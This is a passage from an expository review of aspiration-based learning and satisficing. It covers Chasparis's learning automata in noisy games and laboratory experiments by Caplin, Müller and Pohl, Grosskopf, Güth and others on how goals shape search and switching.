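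Devices could also average out the noise by all holding their acts fixed for a while, but they would have to agree on when to do so. To avoid this, Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, had each device choose through probabilities, as the Bush–Mosteller learner does. After an act with payoff r, the device raises the act's probability p to

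p + λφ(1 − p)

where λ is the learning rate. If r reaches H, φ equals r. If r falls short, φ is r minus a multiple of the shortfall, but never less than a small positive number h. All payoffs must be positive, and H adjusts much more slowly than p.

Suppose p is 0.5, H is 4, λ is 0.06 and h is 0.04, and the device subtracts 30 times the shortfall. A payoff of 5 raises p to 0.65, while a payoff of 3 raises it only to 0.501. A payoff of 4 that the device measures as 3.99 still raises p to 0.61. Disappointment never lowers the probability of an act, whereas it does for the Bush–Mosteller learner, so noise changes the size of a step but not its direction.

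Chasparis proved that as trembles become rare, these devices spend nearly all their time in states where each repeats a single act. This holds even with noisy measurements, provided the errors are small enough to keep every measured payoff above h. Börgers and Sarin's learner, by contrast, can settle completely only on an act whose payoff never varies.

That theorem does not identify the acts, but the companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025), shows that they form a pure Nash equilibrium if the game is weakly acyclic. In such a game, a series of changes, each made by a single player who gains from it, can lead from any outcome to an equilibrium. The result also requires that a player who unilaterally moves from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium outcome is always worse off.

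In games with two equilibria, the aspiration level can change which one the devices reach. In a stag hunt, two players get 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B gets 3. B is safer against an unpredictable partner because it gives 3.5 on average, compared with 3 for A. Devices without an aspiration level end up choosing B. Adding one makes both equilibria very hard to leave, because the first player to switch gets a disappointing payoff. The system then favours A because a player who switches from a mismatch to A gets 5, which reinforces the new act more than the 4 from switching to B.

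The equilibrium is not always the best outcome. When all payoffs are positive, the theorem implies mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the players in Karandikar and colleagues' model mostly cooperate. In some engineering problems, an equilibrium is good enough. For example, when programs choose among ten identical processor cores, the busiest core at any equilibrium carries at most about 1.8 times the load of the busiest core under the best assignment.

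The proof for weakly acyclic games also takes the noise to zero along with the learning rate, so little follows from it about a device that sometimes measures a payoff of 5 as 2.

### How long the devices take

These theorems describe limiting behavior, and the simulations suggest that approaching it can take a long time. Chasparis and colleagues ran their shared-channel simulation, with two users and four power levels, for 2 million rounds to show each user succeeding about half the time.

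Under the two-mood rule, greater precision makes the wait much longer. With ε at 0.01, discontent players are only 2.5 times as likely to accept mutual cooperation as to accept any particular outcome with one defector. Lowering ε to one in a million raises this ratio to about 16, but with c = 2, a content player then experiments only once in a trillion rounds. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) points to work that identifies the best rate of exploration for a much simpler trial-and-error rule and how fast that rule converges.

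For the rule that chooses through probabilities, Chasparis estimated the chance that a single tremble leads the devices to a new resting point. If the new act pays its user u, more than the old one did, the chance is roughly

exp(−1.64 / (λu))

For a payoff of 5, this is about 0.4 per cent when λ is 0.06 and about 5 in 10¹⁵ when λ is 0.01. If the new act disappoints, h replaces u. The chance that one tremble leads out of an equilibrium is then around 10⁻²⁹⁸ with the simulation's settings of λ = 0.06 and h = 0.04.

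The simulated devices nevertheless came to choose A in the stag hunt nearly all the time. They probably got there because of their starting point or through a simultaneous tremble, which the theorem treats as negligible. With the simulation's tremble rate of 4 per cent, both devices tremble to A together about once in 2,500 rounds. Chasparis acknowledges that small learning rates may be too slow for engineering, and suggests starting with large steps to explore quickly and reducing them later.

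## Laboratory tests of whether satisfied people stop looking

Experimenters cannot read a person's aspiration level directly, the way an engineer can read a device's from its program. To test switching rules on people, they have to assign them a goal, infer one from their choices, or ask them to state one.

### People with a higher goal explore less

Cyert and March's account of problemistic search implies that a higher aspiration level leads to more search. Posen and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found that only a little more than half of the studies supported this. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* reports four experiments in which people with a higher goal explored less.

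In a three-armed bandit task, participants played a research manager who invested in one of three product platforms in each of 50 rounds. The platforms paid averages of $25, $20 and $15 in virtual money, and each payment could be up to $10 above or below the average. The experimenters told some participants that the previous manager had averaged $25 a round, told the others $20, and asked everyone to do better. Reaching the goal earned nothing extra, but the five best performers each won a $10 gift certificate.

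In the first experiment, 193 online participants faced arms that never changed:

| Average result | Goal of $25 | Goal of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the best arm | 29.1 | 26.3 |
| Rounds with the worst arm | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Worst arm's share of all rounds away from the best arm | 39% | 42% |
| Total earnings | $1,108.50 | $1,083.10 |

The proposed explanation is that people sort payoffs into successes and failures, and that the goal determines how much they learn from each payoff. In the learning model, a payoff above the aspiration level counts as 1 and a payoff below it counts as −1. The learner moves its estimate for the chosen arm part of the way towards that number, then picks the arm with the highest estimate.

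Suppose one arm pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and a worse one pays between 0 and 1, with every amount in each range equally likely. If the aspiration level H is 1, the better arm succeeds half the time and the worse one never does. If H is 0.75, their success rates are 75 and 25 per cent. A learner tries each arm twice, then picks the one with more successes, tossing a coin if they are tied. The learner picks the worse arm 12.5 per cent of the time when H is 1 and 15.6 per cent when H is 0.75. After six tries of each arm, the figures are 0.8 and 3.4 per cent. The higher H makes the worse arm easier to recognize because that arm always fails.

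The results also count against win-stay lose-shift as a description of these participants. The three arms reached the $20 goal about 80, 55 and 30 per cent of the time, and the $25 goal about 55, 30 and 5 per cent. Someone who left an arm only after a failure, and then picked one of the other two at random, would choose the best arm in 58 per cent of rounds with the lower goal and 47 per cent with the higher one. The participants chose it more often with the higher goal, in 58 per cent of rounds compared with 53 per cent, so they must have remembered more than their last result.

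People with the higher goal did worse at first when the arms' average payoffs changed. In the second experiment, with 200 students in the United States, the averages went from $25, $20 and $15 to $20, $15 and $25 after round 30. Over the next 20 rounds, students with the higher goal chose their old favourite 10.8 times, compared with 8.1 for the others, and earned about $10 less. A third experiment gave 73 people 50 rounds after the change. In the last 20, the group with the higher goal was ahead again and chose the new best arm 13.8 times, compared with 10.1 for the others.

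In the fourth experiment, with 77 students in Singapore, the worst arm's payoff rose to $30 while the other two stayed the same. Students with the higher goal chose the improved arm 3.3 times in 20 rounds, compared with 8.1 for the others. Their old favourite still paid as much as before, and they had mostly stopped trying the arm that was now better.

These results challenge the idea that high aspirations always produce exploration, but they cover only two goals, both within reach. If the goal were above every payoff, all the arms would fall short and the learner could no longer tell them apart. Gilboa and Schmeidler's ambitious gambler keeps trying every arm because its early aspiration level is that high. The model's prediction also depends on fairly fast learning. In simulations, the two goals led to much the same behaviour when the learner moved its estimates only slightly toward each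 new payoff. The participants also chose among three visible options, while a firm that falls short of its goal may search for a technology it has never heard of.

### A working part and a possible replacement

A bandit player can learn about an arm only by choosing it. Müller and Pohl (2025), in *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions*, let people inspect an alternative before choosing and recorded whether they did. Twenty-five participants each made 30 decisions about a component that turns over chocolate bars in a wrapping machine. They could adapt the existing part or replace it with a new one that would take time to build. To check either part, they had to go through four screens and compare figures for effort, cost, output and physical features with set limits.

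Müller and Pohl distinguished two forms of satisficing. In the weak form, people check the new part less often the better the existing one is. Their participants did this, checking the new part in 88 per cent of trials when the existing one failed, 58 per cent when it had a minor flaw and 37 per cent when it had none.

In the strong form, people who have a good enough part don't check the alternative at all, so it should make no difference whether a new part could be ready in time. The results for the whole group contradicted this, because participants with a faultless existing part checked the new one in 37 per cent of trials when it could be ready in time and in only 8 per cent when it couldn't.

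Müller and Pohl then noticed that many participants had started with the new part, and so couldn't yet know whether the existing one was good enough. Among the 14 who started with the existing part in more than 80 per cent of trials, the two figures were 11.9 and 9.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak support for the strong form, because the researchers chose the subgroup after seeing the data and, with 14 people, had only an 8 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the size they found. Looser definitions of the subgroup made the difference larger, but it never became statistically significant.

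The people who started with the new part may have been satisficing too. Seventeen of the 25 participants chose the new part at least once without checking the existing one. They took the first option that was good enough, as Simon's house seller does, but they didn't give priority to the option they already had. A stay-or-switch rule requires that priority, so evidence that people accept good enough options isn't necessarily evidence for such a rule.

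Even people who maximize might skip checking when it takes effort and they have little to gain. The design partly rules out this explanation, because the new part had the higher total score in half of the trials whether or not the existing part had a flaw. Someone who wanted only the highest score therefore had equally good reason to check in both cases. But participants may not have realized this, and a flaw could have led them to expect more from the alternative.

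The effort the task required limits how far the result extends. In other studies, people collected more information than was worth their time, and Müller and Pohl suggest that the mental arithmetic made their own participants more selective. They also could not fully control what participants found acceptable. One participant treated the delivery deadline as unimportant, reasoning that a customer would wait for a much better machine.

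### Searching a list of sums

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) inferred people's aspiration levels from the point at which they stopped searching. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts. Each amount appeared as a sum written out in words, with three or seven additions and subtractions, so its value took some work to find. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students failed to pick the largest amount in 38 per cent of their 657 choices.

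Someone who misses the best option may have stopped looking too soon, or may have looked at everything and miscalculated, and the final choice alone doesn't show which. The main experiment therefore let 76 students change their selection at any time during a round of up to two minutes. The computer later picked a moment at random, and the student's selection at that moment counted. This gave students a reason to keep the best amount found so far selected, so the sequence of selections showed how the search progressed.

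Most students behaved as if they examined the amounts one at a time and kept the best. For almost 70 per cent of them, more than nine tenths of their selections fitted a pattern in which each new selection is worth at least as much as the last. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the level at which the students stopped:

| Options in the list | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
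| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

Students should continue below these levels and stop above them, and they did so in about 86 per cent of cases with the simpler sums and 78 per cent with the harder ones. Stopping at random would give 50 per cent. The estimates assume that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same level, apart from random variation. They fitted a few students badly.

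Two rival explanations fit the results less well. The first is that students searched for a fixed time, but those who found a large amount early stopped sooner. The second is that they examined every amount and made mistakes. This model required very large errors and still predicted too few failures. For the longest and hardest lists, it predicted that students would miss the best amount 44 per cent of the time, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time. Such large errors would also have made students switch to smaller amounts more often than they did.

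The estimates also bear on the objection that satisficing is only maximizing with search costs. An optimal searcher should have a lower stopping level when the sums are harder, because each option takes more effort to evaluate, and the students did. But the level should not depend on the length of the list, because the next option offers the same expected gain for the same effort whether five remain or thirty. The students nevertheless set much higher levels for longer lists.

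Optimal searchers should also have lowered their level as a round went on, because later selections were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. A model with a declining level conflicted with 32 per cent of the comparisons it applied to, against 24 per cent for a fixed level. A third prediction was that the level would be lower in this experiment than in the ordinary version, where only the final choice mattered. This held for four of the six kinds of list.

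Caplin and colleagues suggest that people carry over a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking further in a large set also teaches them what is available. Another possibility is that the students aimed for a large share of the best amount they could hope to find. They knew the distribution of amounts, in which the largest of ten averages about $12 and the largest of forty about $17. This behavior would fit Simon's account of how aspirations adjust.

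Eye-tracking and web browsing data can also be used to test satisficing. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose quickly from sets of different sizes, and concluded that people's stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, sets out what satisficing predicts when researchers can see which items someone looked at and in what order. A person who stops before looking at every item should choose the last one they looked at, which researchers can test without estimating the person's aspiration level. The better the best item they have seen so far, the more likely they should be to stop.

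### Do people judge acts by similar past cases?

Tests of case-based decision theory have mostly concerned similarity. In *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015) had 133 students play a monopolist choosing how much to produce for each of 30 unrelated markets. For every market, students saw four past cases, one for each possible quantity. Each case showed the profit earned and five market conditions, such as wind and humidity. Symbols replaced the actual values of the conditions so that students couldn't rely on existing beliefs about, say, weather and shopping. In two of the four versions of the experiment, students also saw the symbols for the current market's conditions.

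Grosskopf and colleagues assumed that the similarity of a past case is the share of its symbols that match those of the present market, and that H is zero. The table applies this to an example from their instructions, and adds the scores if H were 4,020, the average of the four profits:

| Past case | Profit | Matching conditions | Score if H = 0 | Score if H = 4,020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,380 | 3 of 5 | 1,428 | −984 |
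| 2 | 3,880 | 3 of 5 | 2,328 | −84 |
| 3 | 5,580 | 1 of 5 | 1,116 | 312 |
| 4 | 4,240 | 1 of 5 | 848 | 44 |

With H at zero, the student should choose the quantity from case 2. A simpler rule is to copy the most profitable case, here case 3, whatever the market was like.

Among the 33 students who saw the present market but learned their profits only at the end, the theory predicted choices better than chance for 32. It predicted more than half of the choices correctly for 13 students and more than two thirds for 6. The simpler rule did better than chance for 20 students, and it predicted more than half of the choices correctly for 3 and more than two thirds for 2. When students learned their profit after each choice, neither rule was clearly better. Grosskopf and colleagues had worried that immediate feedback would tempt people to apply what they learned in one market to the next, although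 the markets were unrelated.

The comparison is also relevant to the choice between Gilboa and Schmeidler's two scores, the sum U and the average V. Each quantity appears in only one past case, so V gives that case full weight however poorly it matches. The quantity with the highest V is therefore the one from the most profitable case, which is also the one the simpler rule selects. The students who had to wait for feedback made choices closer to those predicted by U, which gives less weight to poor matches.

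The experiment provides little evidence about aspiration levels. When Grosskopf and colleagues set H at the average of the four profits, the theory no longer predicted more than two thirds of any student's choices. But with H set this way, the theory often made the same predictions as the simpler rule, as it does in the example, so they concluded that comparing aspiration levels would need a different design. The students also had no act to keep or leave, since every market was new.

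Grosskopf and colleagues also had to assume a similarity function, so a wrong prediction could mean that the theory is wrong or only that they chose the wrong function. *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) addresses this measurement problem, though it too concerns similarity more than the aspiration level. If experimenters can measure the similarity weights, they can more easily trace a failed prediction to a particular assumption, such as the combination condition that the experiment on house prices rejected.

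*Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) tests whether people reason from cases even when they could work out the probabilities. Participants watched draws from lotteries and then put a value on one of them. When the payoffs were negatively correlated, Bayesian reasoning could explain participants' estimates of their chances of winning, but not the values they gave. People may therefore reason differently when they judge the odds than when they value a lottery, although this result alone doesn't show that they used case-based scores to decide.

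A game gives people repeated experience with the same acts, so it is closer to a choice between staying and switching. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, simulated case-based agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma from an earlier experiment by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari. They searched for the parameter values that best matched the agents' cooperation rate over time to that of the human players. The theory fitted the human rate over time better than the existing statistical model did.

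This comparison tests similarity, memory and the aspiration level together. A good fit supports the combination, but an unsuitable similarity function might make up for an unsuitable aspiration level. The comparison also uses the players' overall rate of cooperation, and many different individual rules can produce the same rate.

### Asking people what would satisfy them

If a researcher infers an aspiration level from the choices it is meant to explain, almost any choice can look satisfactory. The researcher would conclude that someone who stopped at $10 wanted no more than that, and that someone who kept looking did. Caplin and colleagues limited this freedom by assuming that everyone with the same kind of list had the same level. Assigning people a goal avoids the circularity, but they may not adopt it. The manager told to beat $25 may have been content with $20, and Müller and Pohl's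 participant set aside the deadline. Researchers who study firms face the same difficulty with less control, because they cannot assign a target or hold the alternatives fixed.

Güth (2008), in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, argued that experimenters should ask people for their aspirations directly and pay them according to their answers. For instance, an investor might state one aspiration for a good market and another for a bad one before deciding how much to put into shares. If the investment earns at least the aspiration for the market that occurs, the investor receives the aspiration and gives up any excess. If it earns less, the investor loses nearly everything.

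People satisfice much more often when their pay depends on the aspirations they state. In earlier investment experiments that asked for aspirations but didn't tie pay to them, usually no more than half of the participants chose an option that met their own aspirations. In a savings experiment that Güth ran with two colleagues, people didn't know whether their simulated life would be long or short, or whether their future income would be high or low. They stated an aspiration for each of the four combinations. Nearly all of those paid according to their aspirations satisficed after the first round, while a group whose stated aspirations had no consequences did so less consistently.

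The obvious objection is that this payment rule builds satisficing into the incentives, since participants who receive only what they aspired to have no reason to seek more. Güth replied that the rule captures what an aspiration normally means, because people care mainly about reaching it and much less about exceeding it. But whether they do is part of what the experiment should test. The high share of satisficers shows that people can learn to set goals and meet them when they are paid to, but not whether they would do so otherwise.

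Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, compared people who had to state aspirations with people who did not. Their 298 participants, students at Luiss University in Rome, divided money between a safe bond and a risky asset in 18 problems and then faced the same 18 again. How they divided it determined their chance of winning €14 instead of €4. About half first had to state the chance of winning €14 they aspired to in a boom, when the risky asset paid off, and in a slump, when it was lost.

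Suppose a student aspires to a 60 per cent chance of winning €14 in a boom, and the investment gives at least that. In a slump, the investment gives less than the student aspires to, so the student has no chance of winning. If the probability of a boom is 14 per cent, the student's overall chance of winning is 0.14 × 60, or 8.4 per cent.

Students met both of their aspirations in about 80 per cent of choices, but many of these aspirations were modest. Even when their investment made €14 certain in a boom, they had asked on average for only about a 70 per cent chance. Someone who aims that far below what is available will count as a satisficer after almost any reasonable choice, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that aspirations guided the search.

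Students who stated aspirations also made worse investments. In the second half of the experiment, students who chose freely had a chance of winning about 5 or 6 percentage points below the best possible. For those who stated aspirations, the gap was 13 or 14 points, not counting what they lost by aiming too low or too high. Practice helped the students who chose freely more. Di Cagno and colleagues conclude that forming aspirations for payment seems to crowd out better decisions. But the two groups differed both in what they had to state and in how they earned money, so the extra work and the payment rule could each be responsible.

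In Van Baal's reservation-price experiment, a shopper's stated limit did not set the price, so participants were not paid the aspirations they stated. That works for a single purchase, where the aspiration level is a price. In a repeated choice, an experimenter would have to ask again as the level changed, and each question could remind participants of a goal they would otherwise have ignored. The experimenter could detect this effect by asking only half of them, as Di Cagno and colleagues did, keeping the payment rule the same for everyone, and checking whether both halves leave a disappointing act equally often.
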